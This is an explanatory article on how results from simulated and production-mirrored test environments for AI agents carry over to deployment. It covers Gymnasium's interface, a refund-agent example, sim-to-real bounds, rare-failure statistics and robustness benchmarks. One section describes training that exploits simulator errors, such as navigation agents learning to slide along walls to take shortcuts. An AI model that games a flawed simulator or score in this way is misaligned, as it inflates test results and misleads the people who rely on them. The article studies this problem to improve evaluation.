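# Simulated and production-mirrored environments for AI agents: how well results carry over to deployment

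## What simulated and production-mirrored environments are

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Each tool call is a structured request to a program, such as a database query or an instruction to a payment service. The agent's environment consists of the tools, the data behind them, the users it talks to, the rules it must follow and the scoring of the result. In production, when the system is in real use, an agent's actions affect real customers and money, so developers do much of their training and testing elsewhere. They build simulated environments, in which the tools, data or users are imitations. Some also build production-mirrored environments, which are isolated copies that reproduce production's software, tool formats, permissions, data or traffic as closely as is practical. The term "production-mirrored"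 has no standard definition. Transfer is the extent to which a result from one environment holds in another.

### Reset, step and what they take for granted

The usual way of connecting an agent to an environment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving scores. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put a collection of test problems behind a common interface, so that the same learning program could run on an Atari game or a simulated robot. OpenAI did little to maintain Gym after its release. According to the Farama Foundation (2022), a nonprofit that maintains open-source software for the field, nobody was maintaining Gym by late 2020, and OpenAI handed over the code early the next year. The foundation released its own continuation, Gymnasium, in October 2022.

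Nearly all interaction with the environment goes through two calls, `reset` and `step`. `reset` puts the environment into a starting state and returns the agent's first observation. `step` carries out one action and returns five values, which the Farama Foundation's *Env* reference page defines. The observation is what the agent sees next; in CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, it is four numbers for positions and velocities. The reward is a number that scores the action just taken. `terminated` is true when the task has ended, in success or failure, and `truncated` is true when something outside the task, usually a time limit, has cut the attempt short. `info` contains diagnostics for the developer, sometimes including facts left out of the agent's observation. The loop runs until either flag is true, and starting again requires another call to `reset`.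 One run from `reset` to the end of the loop is an episode, and the full record of an episode is a trajectory.

Gym originally had a single "done" flag, which was later split to distinguish true endings from time limits. The distinction matters because many learning algorithms score an action by its immediate reward plus an estimate of future rewards. That estimate must be zero after a true ending but must be kept after a time limit, since the task could have continued. When the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* appeared, only one of the four top search results for a tutorial on a standard algorithm handled this correctly. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give the example of a racing car. If the finish line terminates the episode, a car about to crash just beyond it receives no penalty, whereas in production the car would keep going and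 crash.

Gymnasium's built-in tasks range from Blackjack and small grid puzzles to simulated robots, and they share some assumptions. The simulation advances only when `step` is called, so nothing changes while the agent chooses an action. Actions always reach the simulation. Frozen Lake makes the player slip at random, but by a fixed rule, and no task reports an error for an action it has carried out. The standard interface supports one agent, and a separate library, PettingZoo, supports several. The reward is known and returned at every step. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes contrasting conditions in control systems and software services: data are scarce, delays may be large or unknown, safety limits apply during learning too, and often nobody has written down the full objective.

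The easiest of these assumptions to overlook is that the environment can be reset at will. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, estimated that typical set-ups restore the starting state every 100 to 1,000 steps, which for a robot means every few seconds or minutes. When they made resets rare, both standard methods and methods designed to work without resets struggled. Some states also can't be undone, as when a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach.

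Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation describes a framework for training language-model agents through "Gymnasium-style" calls. A committee that includes Meta's PyTorch team, Nvidia and Microsoft steers the framework. In simulation mode, every tool call passes through `step`, so the trainer controls timing, rewards and when the episode ends. Hugging Face's *Simulation vs Production Mode* explains that in production mode, the server removes the web addresses for `reset`, `step` and `state`, and clients call the tools directly.

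### A support agent that issues refunds

An online shop might have a support agent that answers customers and issues refunds. The agent can read and update an orders database, and it can use a payment API, the interface for asking an outside provider to send money back. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's refund policy, calls the payment API, marks the order as refunded and tells the customer.

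In Gymnasium's terms, the observation is the customer's message or a tool's output, and the action is the agent's next message or tool call. The reward might be 1 if the right order ends up refunded for the right amount and 0 otherwise. An episode terminates when the conversation closes, or is truncated if it reaches a limit of, say, thirty turns.

*τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which a second language model plays the customer, and the agent can read or change a hidden database only through API tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists processing refunds among the changes those tools can make. The retail half of the benchmark is small. *CAST* (2026) counts 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which write to the database.

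### Levels of realism

The shop could try out its agent at any of seven levels, from a puzzle to live customers.

| Level | What is real | What is imitated |
|---|---|---|
| Toy task | The agent's choice among a few actions | Everything else; the shop shrinks to states such as "requested" and "refunded" |
| Tools imitated by a language model | Tool names and the format of a call | Every reply: a language model makes up the order and the payment confirmation |
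| Hand-written mock with a stored state | Consistent bookkeeping: a refunded order stays refunded | The payment API, the orders, the customer |
| Real software with invented data | A shop program that actual merchants run, with its own errors and quirks | Orders, customers, money |
| Production-mirrored copy | The shop's own code, tool formats and permissions, perhaps its data with personal details masked | The movement of money, colleagues at work on the same orders, usually the customer |
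| Replayed production traffic | Requests that actual customers sent, in their original order | Any reaction to what the agent does differently from the record |
| Limited live use | Everything | Nothing; the shop caps the amounts, restricts the agent to a few customers or has an employee approve each refund |

Cost, risk and repeatability don't all change together from one row of this table to the next. Toy tasks and tool simulators both pose no risk to customers, but they differ in cost and repeatability. A toy task costs almost nothing to run, and with a fixed random seed it can run identically every time. A tool simulator, the language model that makes up replies, saves the work of programming a shop, but the developer pays for every reply, and the same query may return a different order on the next run.

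A mock takes time to program, but it can then start every attempt from the same state, because a script can restore its database. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) automated much of the programming. They gathered more than 30,000 API descriptions, sorted them into over 1,000 domains, and generated a database and tool code for each domain. Clones of well-known apps also belong at this level. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They report that a website replica costs about $20,000 and a good copy of a product as complex as Slack around $300,000, with each task adding $200 to $2,000. One lab researcher told them that many clones are hastily generated, buggy websites of no use for training. Such bugs also make a clone differ from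 production, and an agent can learn to work around them.

The main difficulty with using real software is preparing a realistic starting state. In *The Tool Decathlon*, the paper behind the Toolathlon benchmark, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that a realistic Gmail inbox with hundreds of senders would require hundreds of Google accounts for every user of the benchmark, and a clean-up before every run. For part of the benchmark, they therefore installed open-source equivalents on their own machines, such as Poste.io in place of Gmail and WooCommerce in place of Shopify. Each task runs in its own container, a sealed package of software that starts from the same state every time, and evaluating one model on all 108 tasks took about 70 minutes. Runs are still not fully repeatable, because a few tasks depend on live facts such as train times.

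Keeping a production-mirrored copy requires running a second installation, masking personal data and updating the copy whenever the product changes. A particular danger is that a live password or address left in the copy would turn a test refund into a real one. Replaying traffic costs little once the shop has recorded it, but the recordings contain private conversations. The replay also works only until the agent does something the recorded employee didn't. If the employee asked for a photo of the lamp and the agent immediately offers a refund, the recording has no customer reply to that offer. Limited live use doesn't have this problem, but mistakes lose the shop money and customers' trust, and no one can repeat the same complaint with the same customer.

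The order is therefore rough. Replayed traffic contains more authentic requests than a production copy does, but it responds less realistically to the agent's actions. Designers also choose how to simulate the customer separately from how to simulate the tools. A language model can play the customer in a perfect copy of the shop, and a real person can type complaints into a crude mock.

Published labels do not follow these levels, and "real environment" in a paper seldom means production. Li and colleagues compare benchmarks in a table with a "Real Env" column, for those whose states and observations come from real-world software rather than artificial databases. They tick that column for AppWorld, a set of imitation phone and web apps. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark built on a simulated phone, lists AppWorld among "synthetic" environments. τ-bench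 has "Real-World Domains" in its subtitle because it covers retail and air travel, but its customers and orders are invented. Even OpenEnv's production mode only changes who controls the session, so a demonstration tool that echoes its input can run in it. It is more useful to check which of the tools, data and users in a paper were imitations.

### What a mock leaves out

Mocks are useful for catching ordinary mistakes. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a fake payment processor that checks the format of the card details but doesn't charge anyone. It exposes malformed requests and steps in the wrong order before they reach a real payment system. Its weakness is that it always returns success.

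A timeout can lead an agent to issue the same refund twice. Suppose the agent asks the provider to refund $80, and the provider sends the money but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees an error, and if it tries again, the customer receives $160. Payment systems commonly guard against this with an idempotency key, a unique label on the request that lets the provider recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice. A mock that never loses a reply gives the same score to an agent that sends the key and one that does not. Fang and colleagues express the underlying simplification as a formula in which a tool's response is equivalent to reading or writing a stored database. The formula has no term for a write that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists timeouts, partial API failures, delay and fees among the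 conditions that idealised training leaves out.

Other refusals have nothing to do with whether the customer is owed a refund. A provider with a rate limit accepts only so many calls a minute, so an agent that checks forty orders one by one may finish in the mock but be cut off halfway through in production. Credentials also expire, which produces a "not authorised" message. The message is about the shop's access, but an agent could misread it and tell the customer that she is not entitled to a refund.

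The data can also cause problems. Large databases often serve reads from copies that lag slightly, so an agent that checks its own work may get a stale read, find no record of the refund it just issued, and issue a second one. Other people may make concurrent edits, such as a colleague sending a replacement lamp after the agent reads the order but before it issues the refund. The provider may change the schema, for example by switching an amount field from dollars to cents, so that a refund entered as 80 pays 80 cents instead of $80. Some records are dirty, such as one customer with two accounts or an order with no currency. τ-bench is designed so that each task has only one possible outcome under the shop's policy, which makes scoring unambiguous but excludes the cases in which an employee would stop and ask.

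Froger and colleagues observe that most agent benchmarks also leave out the passage of time, because the environment changes only when the agent acts, as in Gymnasium. In their own environment, the clock runs while the agent thinks, and one part of the benchmark adds random tool failures and changes to the tools' call formats. They too shielded the agent from some real-world disruptions, though. When the service that supplied the model's answers had outages or hit rate limits, they paused the simulated clock and then moved it forward by a matching amount.

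Finally, writes to a mock can be undone. After a wrong refund, `reset` puts the money back. In production, the refund is irreversible in practice, because the shop would have to ask the customer to return money already in her account.

A mock's score can still be a correct measure of how an agent performs in the mock. A developer can also program any of these faults into the mock, but only if someone has thought of it.

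### Senses in which a result can transfer

A result can "transfer" in several senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Suppose the shop tests three agents in a mock environment and then, under supervision, with live customers. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Refund requests handled correctly, mock | Same measure, production | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 62% | 28 points |
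| B | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| C | 70% | 41% | 29 points |

A beats B and B beats C in both the mock and the real setting, but their scores don't carry over. Someone could therefore have used the mock to choose well among the three agents, but would have been badly wrong to promise management 90%. The last column shows what Liu and colleagues call the sim-to-real gap, an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real setting.

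Now suppose that the developers train agent C further in the mock. Its score rises from 70% to 82% there and from 41% to 45% in production. The direction of change transfers, but only a third of the gain does (4 of 12 points). C now outscores B in the mock, 82% to 80%, but still trails it by ten points with live customers. A ranking that held among agents with no training in the mock may therefore not hold once one of them has trained there.

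The remaining sense concerns the rate of a single type of failure. In 1,000 conversations with the mock, none of the agents refunds anyone twice, because the mock never loses a confirmation. In production, agent A issues a double refund four times in 1,000 conversations and agent B does so once. A shop that worries more about double refunds than slow service might prefer B, but it couldn't discover this difference by running more conversations in the same mock.

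## What theory says about the gap

The invented agents in the table above lost 25 to 29 points when they moved from a mock to live customers. Reinforcement-learning theory shows how small differences at single steps add up over a task and why training in a simulator can widen the gap, but it can't predict the loss for a particular shop.

### Decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the refund example, one state is "lamp paid for, no refund yet". The action "refund $80" might lead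 to "refunded and confirmed" 99.5% of the time and to "refunded, confirmation lost" the other 0.5%.

In an MDP the agent can see the state, but the support agent often can't. After a timeout it doesn't know whether the provider sent the money, because the error message is the same in both cases. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by adding a rule for what the agent observes in each hidden state. The agent must then choose its actions based on everything it has seen and done so far. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use in general as a POMDP. The hidden state includes what the user wants, how each tool really works and whether each service is running properly. The agent sees only the conversation, the tools' descriptions and the replies to its earlier calls.

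Liu and colleagues write the sim-to-real gap of a policy as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π),

where ψ_s and ψ_r are its simulated and real scores. Because the gap depends on π, a simulator doesn't have one gap but a different one for each agent, and for each measure. Nor does a gap of zero prove that the simulator is accurate. A mock with unusually difficult customers and unusually reliable tools could produce the right score by accident, and the agreement would disappear as soon as someone corrected either error.

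### Four channels

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the decision process: observation, action, transition and reward. For each part, they take a known problem from robotics, look for its counterpart in tool use and suggest applying the robotics remedy. Their paper is a research agenda, and they did not test the remedies on tool-using agents.

The observation channel is what the agent perceives. A robot simulator can supply the exact position of every object, while a real camera is noisy, delayed and sometimes blocked. A tool-using agent may meet typos, faulty speech transcripts or a language missing from its tests. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions changed from English to Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right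 tool, but filled in its parameters in Chinese where the tool expected English. Domain randomization, a classical remedy, trains the agent on many varied versions of a simulation so that reality is more likely to fall within their range. Roboticists also align the features that a network extracts from simulated and real images, or combine several sensors so that an error in one matters less.

Actions can differ too. Simulated motors often execute commands exactly and immediately, while real ones respond late and with varying force. A software agent acts through tools, and a test may offer one obvious refund tool where production offers three with similar names. Real tool calls also take time to complete. Roboticists train controllers with delays and with noise added to their commands. They also use action shielding, which blocks or corrects unsafe commands before they reach the motors. In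 the shop, a shield could be a few lines of code that reject any refund larger than the price of the order.

A transition gap means the same action has different consequences in simulation and in deployment. In a simulator with the wrong friction, a push moves a box the wrong distance, and a mock payment service without timeouts leaves out a failure that can follow a real call. Engineers can randomize the friction, correct the simulator with real measurements, or train the agent for the worst case within a set of possible dynamics.

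The reward channel covers everything the simulated score leaves out. A robot's reward may describe the task incompletely, and a late or badly executed movement may earn a different reward from the one the simulator gave. A tool-using agent that earns 1 for every correct refund has no reason to avoid a slow or expensive tool. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards and, under suitable conditions, doesn't change which policy is best. Reward augmentation uses a little real data to correct the simulated reward.

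The channels overlap. When a refund confirmation is lost, the problem starts as a difference in transitions and reaches the agent as an observation. If the agent then issues a second refund, this counts against it only if the reward registers the duplicate. Zhou and colleagues class misleading tool descriptions as a reward problem, although the agent reads them as part of its observation. Liu and colleagues call the transition mismatch "often most severe" but also cite experiments in which changes to reward did the most damage, so they don't settle which channel matters most.

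### How small differences add up

Suppose the same agent handles the same request in the mock and in production. After each action, the agent receives a response, such as a tool's reply or the customer's next message, and the data may change. The total variation distance between the mock and production at that step is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If a payment call always succeeds in the mock but times out 0.5% of the time in production, the distance at that step is 0.5%. Let ε be the largest such distance at any step and H the number of steps.

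Now imagine the two runs side by side, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. While their histories are identical, the agent has the same input in both and can take the same action. The outcomes of that action then need to differ with a probability of at most ε. The runs therefore stay identical through all H steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^H, and identical runs either both succeed or both fail. The two success rates can differ by no more than

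1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

The simpler bound on the right-hand side holds because the chance that at least one of H things goes wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

With ε = 0.5% and 40 tool calls, Hε is 20 percentage points, and the more exact expression gives 18.2 points. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks in the mock could therefore drop to about 72% in production, even though every call behaves as it did in the mock at least 99.5% of the time. If production customers also make different requests from those in the test, the distance between the two mixes of requests adds to the possible drop.

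The version for tasks without a fixed length is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. It uses a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which rewards are multiplied once for each step of delay. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both environments, the discounted totals differ by at most γε/(1 − γ)². The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the error is at most γε/(1 − γ) as a share of the maximum. With the same ε and γ = 0.975, which corresponds to a horizon of about 40 steps, that is 19.5%. If the rewards also differ by up to some amount at each step, the lemma adds a term that grows only in proportion to the horizon. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the lemma into the same two stages as the argument above. It first limits the difference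 in scores by the distance between whole trajectories, then breaks the difference down into errors at each step.

### Why the real loss may be much smaller

The simple bound, Hε, becomes useless for long tasks. At 400 calls it is 200 percentage points, but two success rates can differ by at most 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof subtracts a new share of the probability at every step without accounting for what it has already subtracted, so the total can exceed 100%. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions, as in the bound 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is 87 points at 400 calls.

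Lobel and Parr also show that their bound can't be improved without further assumptions, by constructing a case that reaches it. In one environment the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The worst case requires mistakes from which the agent can't recover. Many differences between a mock and production are less serious, since an agent can often wait after a timeout, check the order and try again. A double refund is closer to the worst case because it is harder to undo. If the agent in the 40-call example recovered from nine in ten of the deviations, it would lose about 1.8 points instead of 18.2.

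Total variation also counts differences that have no effect. If the mock's payment tool replies "Refund issued" and the real one replies "Refund processed", the distance between the two is 100% and the bound allows any result, even though the agent may treat the messages identically. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room in which a television shows static. A simulator that omits the static copies the room poorly but still serves the agent's purposes perfectly, because the static never affects the agent's reward.

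Finally, ε is the error in the worst state, but only the states the agent visits can affect its score. A badly simulated gift-card tool, for example, adds nothing to the gap if the agent never calls it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) therefore states the simulation lemma using the average error over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator. Suppose that 38 of the 40 calls are database reads that the mock reproduces perfectly, and the other two are payment calls with an error of 5% each. The worst-case formula gives 40 × 5%, or 200 points, but adding up the errors along the agent's path gives 10.

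### Why training seeks out the simulator's errors

Rearranging the definition of the gap gives ψ_s(π) = ψ_r(π) + G(π). Training in a simulator raises the simulated score, ψ_s(π). It can do this by making the agent better at the real task, which raises ψ_r(π), or by finding behaviour that the simulator overrates, which raises G(π). The simulated score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Training an agent in a mock environment can widen the gap even if the mock doesn't change. Suppose the mock leaves out the provider's rate limit. Before training, the agent looks up an order three times per conversation, so the missing limit has no effect. During training, it learns that checking the database before every sentence prevents mistakes, and its score rises. In production, the provider cuts it off after a few customers because it now makes enough calls to hit the limit.

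In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found a physical example in Habitat, a simulator for robot navigation. Habitat let simulated robots slide along walls they hit, and agents learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts through space that a robot can't enter. The same policies failed badly on a real robot because its bump sensors stop it on contact.

Dann and colleagues relate the gap to how well the recorded data cover the states that a trained agent visits. A simulator that learns from recorded data is accurate, at best, in the states that the data contain. The bound on the gap grows by a factor of κ if the agent visits some state up to κ times as often as it appears in the data, and there is no bound if the agent visits states that the data lack. They note that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that an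 agent learns to reach repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against an adversary that looks for the policy with the largest gap. On continuous control tasks, this cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, but finding the errors requires more data from the real environment.

The damage from training is limited if ε holds in every state that any policy could reach. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator then falls short of the best policy in reality by at most twice the bound, because the simulator may overrate the first and underrate the second, each by up to the bound. In the 40-call example, that would be about 36 points.

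### What a clean test record shows about rare failures

Developers can miss a rare failure even in a perfect copy of production if they don't run the agent enough times. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n such runs, the highest plausible p at the usual 95% confidence level is the value that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for medical trials, gives the exact solution as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. Drug-safety researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when a trial shows no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

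After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the shop's failure rate is therefore 1%. At 100,000 production tasks a day, up to 1,000 daily failures would be consistent with that result. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the shop would need 300,000 clean runs. In the earlier example, agent A issued a double refund in four of every 1,000 live conversations. A test of 300 conversations in a perfect copy would include no double refunds about 30% of the time.

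*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by volume and states that this assumes independent events. The expected number of failures doesn't depend on that assumption, but how much the number varies does, since one outage at the payment provider could cause a month's worth of double refunds in an hour. Independence matters more for the test itself. If the 300 runs are ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, and each scenario either always or never causes the failure, the shop has effectively tested ten cases, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

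Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets for language models usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Failures can therefore appear after release even if users ask exactly the kind of question that the developers tested. To forecast these failures from a small test, they estimate the probability of a bad answer to each query, instead of recording only whether one occurred, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

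Both this method and the rule of three require test cases drawn from the same distribution as production cases. If the mock differs from production, the uncertainty from that mismatch adds to the uncertainty from the limited sample. After 300 clean runs of 40 calls each, with ε = 0.5% per call, the production failure rate could be as high as 1% from the limited sample plus 18.2% from the mismatch. Ten times as many clean runs would reduce the 1% to 0.1% but leave the 18.2% unchanged.

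### What roboticists did about it

Robotics researchers met these problems years before language-model agents existed. They used domain randomization, which trains robots in simulations where textures, masses, friction and sensor noise vary between episodes. Later versions widened the range of variation as the robot improved, or adjusted it with data from real trials. No single version of the simulation has to be accurate, but someone must still choose what to vary, and randomizing friction doesn't prepare a robot for a loose cable. Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to tool use, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and physical clutter with distracting tools.

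Grounding methods make the simulator more realistic. Researchers record what happens on the real robot and learn a correction that makes simulated transitions resemble the recorded ones. Liu and colleagues propose the same kind of correction for tools, which would add realistic errors to a mock tool's clean replies. Grounding needs real data, and the correction works only as well as that data covers what the agent will later do.

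A different approach is to measure how well a simulator predicts real results. Kadian and colleagues scanned a room with cardboard obstacles and ran nine navigation models over the same routes in the scan and on a real robot, for a total of 810 runs. They computed the correlation between simulated and real success across the models, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. With the settings of Habitat's 2019 competition, which allowed sliding and had no motor noise, the correlation was 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real results varied widely. The team then tried sliding on and off with different amounts of motor noise, and the correlation was highest, at 0.844, with sliding off and no noise. Adding motor noise didn't improve the prediction, even though the noise was modelled on measurements of real robots. The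 team chose the best settings using these nine models in this room, so a new set of models might well show a weaker correlation.

Recent results on how well simulation matches reality vary widely. *RoboWorld* (2026), which replaces the physical scene with a learned video simulator, reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-robot leaderboard across eight policies. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models in simulation and on real robots and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58. All nine did worse in reality, especially on tasks that need precise alignment, such as inserting tubes. The two papers used different simulators and tasks, so both can be right. How carefully a simulation is built also matters. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, describes a two-armed robot cell for which a carefully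 built replica had a mean score error of 7 points, compared with 17.5 for a standard recipe.

Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated even when the gap between them is large. The correlation is 0.98 for the three invented support agents in the earlier table, although each loses at least 25 points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the coefficient can also be unstable when the real success rates are close together. A measure of rank agreement is more useful for choosing between models, particularly one that penalises ranking two models in the wrong order more heavily when the real difference between them is large.

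### The size of ε

None of these results gives the value of ε for an actual system. The shop would have to measure it by making the same calls from the same states in the mock and in production. By the rule of three, showing that one kind of call differs at most 0.5% of the time takes about 600 matched pairs with no mismatches, and the shop would need to repeat this for every kind of state that affects the outcome. Testing refunds this way means issuing a real refund for each pair. Free-text replies will rarely match word for word, so someone must first decide which differences matter. The estimate also goes out of date when the provider changes its software, or when further training leads the agent into states that nobody measured.

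Comparing final scores on a limited number of real tasks takes less work than estimating ε. Li and colleagues describe SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few paired real trials to produce a confidence interval for real performance. When simulated outcomes predicted the real ones poorly, the interval was no narrower than one computed from the real trials alone. Most of the results in their survey came from simulation alone.

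## Experiments that add deployment faults to clean tests

Measuring how much a mock differs from production requires real refunds and hundreds of matched calls. Many researchers run a cheaper experiment without using production. They take a test that agents often pass, add a fault that occurs in deployed systems, such as a typo or a timeout (called a perturbation), and run the agents again. Since nothing else changes, they can attribute the drop in the average score to the fault.

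This drop measures how sensitive an agent is to a fault. Zhou and colleagues call it a sim-to-real gap, but both scores come from test environments, one clean and one altered. To predict losses in production, a developer would also need to know how often the fault occurs there and whether the reaction rewarded in the test is the right one on a live system.

### One fault in one tool call

Zhou and colleagues built AgentRobustBench from 199 tasks in five published collections. In each task, the agent has a single turn to read a request and a short list of tools and produce the right call. Applying 22 types of perturbation gives 3,522 altered tasks, or 3,721 including the clean ones.

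Zhou and colleagues looked for evidence that each fault type occurs outside the laboratory. For 18 types, they found a matching bug report on GitHub. In one report, a user's typo ended up in the name of a nonexistent tool, which crashed the program. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent software froze. For the other four types, they relied on looser matches and published measurements. They reread every report and replaced two that described different problems.

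The experiment covered 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model from 2025. The models scored between 52% and 78% on the clean tasks.

| Channel | Examples of perturbations | Typical drop, 21 models | Drop for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos, reworded requests and tool descriptions | Under 5 points | 4.9 points |
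| Action | A second tool with the same name, a similar but wrong tool | 10 to 20 points | 15.7 points |
| Transition | A timeout, rate limit or expired login on the first call | About 30 points | 27.6 points |
| Reward-relevant metadata | Misleading tool names, advertised costs and response times | About 40 points | 32.6 points |

Larger models were not consistently more robust. In LoopTool, a family trained for tool use, clean accuracy rose from 71% for the 8-billion version to 78% for the 32-billion version, but the transition drop also grew, from 30 to 40 points, and the reward drop from 43 to 51. After runtime errors, the larger version was less accurate than the smaller one, at 38% against 42%. In the Qwen3 family, runtime errors hurt the 32-billion model more than the 8-billion one, but misleading metadata hurt it less. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which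 injects late, missing and wrong replies between agents and their tools, states in its subtitle that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". The comparison in AgentRobustBench stops at 32 billion parameters, however, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of frontier models.

### Which reactions earn points

The large reward drop comes partly from two perturbation types that abbreviate the name of the correct tool. In a published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the clean list contains the tool `country_info.capital`. The perturbation adds `cou_info.cap` and makes it the only correct answer. A model that called the original tool with the right country scored zero, even though the user hadn't asked for a cheaper or faster tool. o4-mini lost about 60 points on the two abbreviated types, but only 10 to 16 on the other four reward types. Most of the smaller models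 lost far more on those four, so misleading metadata does confuse them, but the 40-point average overstates the problem for a stronger model.

Runtime errors raise a similar difficulty. The test software intercepts the agent's first call, returns an error message in place of the result and gives the agent one more turn. The agent earns full credit if it repeats the correct call and no credit if it explains the problem to the user instead.

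This rule makes sense for a brief server fault, where o4-mini lost only 9.5 points. It lost 8.5 points on timeouts and 4.0 on unreadable replies, but 61.3 on errors for invalid or expired credentials and 63.8 on rate-limit errors. On a live system, retrying with the same expired credentials would fail again, and an agent that has hit a rate limit should wait. Some of the behaviour behind o4-mini's largest drops may therefore have been sensible. Without those two error types, its average transition drop would be about 10 points instead of 27.6.

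Zhou and colleagues also examined how one small model, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, failed after runtime errors. Across 808 failures, the model made a call with the wrong name or parameters in 53% and made no call in the other 47%. In one case, it correctly requested a bank balance, but after a timeout it asked the user for the access token again. These percentages don't isolate the effect of the errors, because the model also fails 72 of the 199 tasks when no errors are injected. At that rate, about 432 of the 808 failures would be expected without any injected error.

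A single error is also a mild test. When the timeout recurred up to three times, this model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

### Training on perturbed tasks

Zhou and colleagues then tried domain randomization as a remedy. They started with ToolRL, an existing training recipe, and a small open model with 3 billion parameters. In ToolRL, the model produces several answers to each task, a program scores each answer's format, tool name and parameters, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. They kept the code and settings but replaced the clean training tasks with 3,905 perturbed ones, spread evenly over the 16 types of observation, action and reward perturbation. They called the result ToolRL-DR.

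None of the six runtime errors appeared in training, and the test tasks were separate from the training tasks. The errors arise only after the agent acts, so a fixed list of prompts and correct answers can't contain them.

Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% compared with 63.8% for the model trained on clean tasks. The reward drop shrank from 45.0 to 33.1 points. The transition drop shrank by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though the model had never trained on a runtime error. The action drop stayed at about 14 points.

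Zhou and colleagues think that practice with misleading tool names helped with timeouts because it made the model more persistent. Failures without any call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. The model gave up less often, and some of its extra attempts succeeded. But about 43% of the added successes involved rate limits and expired credentials, the errors for which an immediate retry is least likely to work on a live system. No training task included a failed call, so the training data could not have taught the model when a retry is safe and when, as in the refund example, it could send the money twice.

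Another experiment tested whether training on some perturbations helps with others that can be written into a prompt. The model trained on clean tasks answered 18.8% of the reward-perturbed tasks correctly. Training only on observation and action perturbations raised this to 23.0%, so the benefit extended somewhat to perturbations not covered in training. A training set of the same size that also included reward perturbations raised it much more, to 30.3%.

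### Phones, languages and the order of the channels

AndroidWorld is a set of 116 tasks in which an agent operates apps on an emulated Android phone, and a program checks whether it succeeded. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added a layer between the agent and the emulator that can apply 24 perturbations. Some change the display, for example by rotating it or enlarging the text. Others interrupt the task with an advertisement or permission request, or delay or drop the agent's taps. Each task received one perturbation, which was the same for every model.

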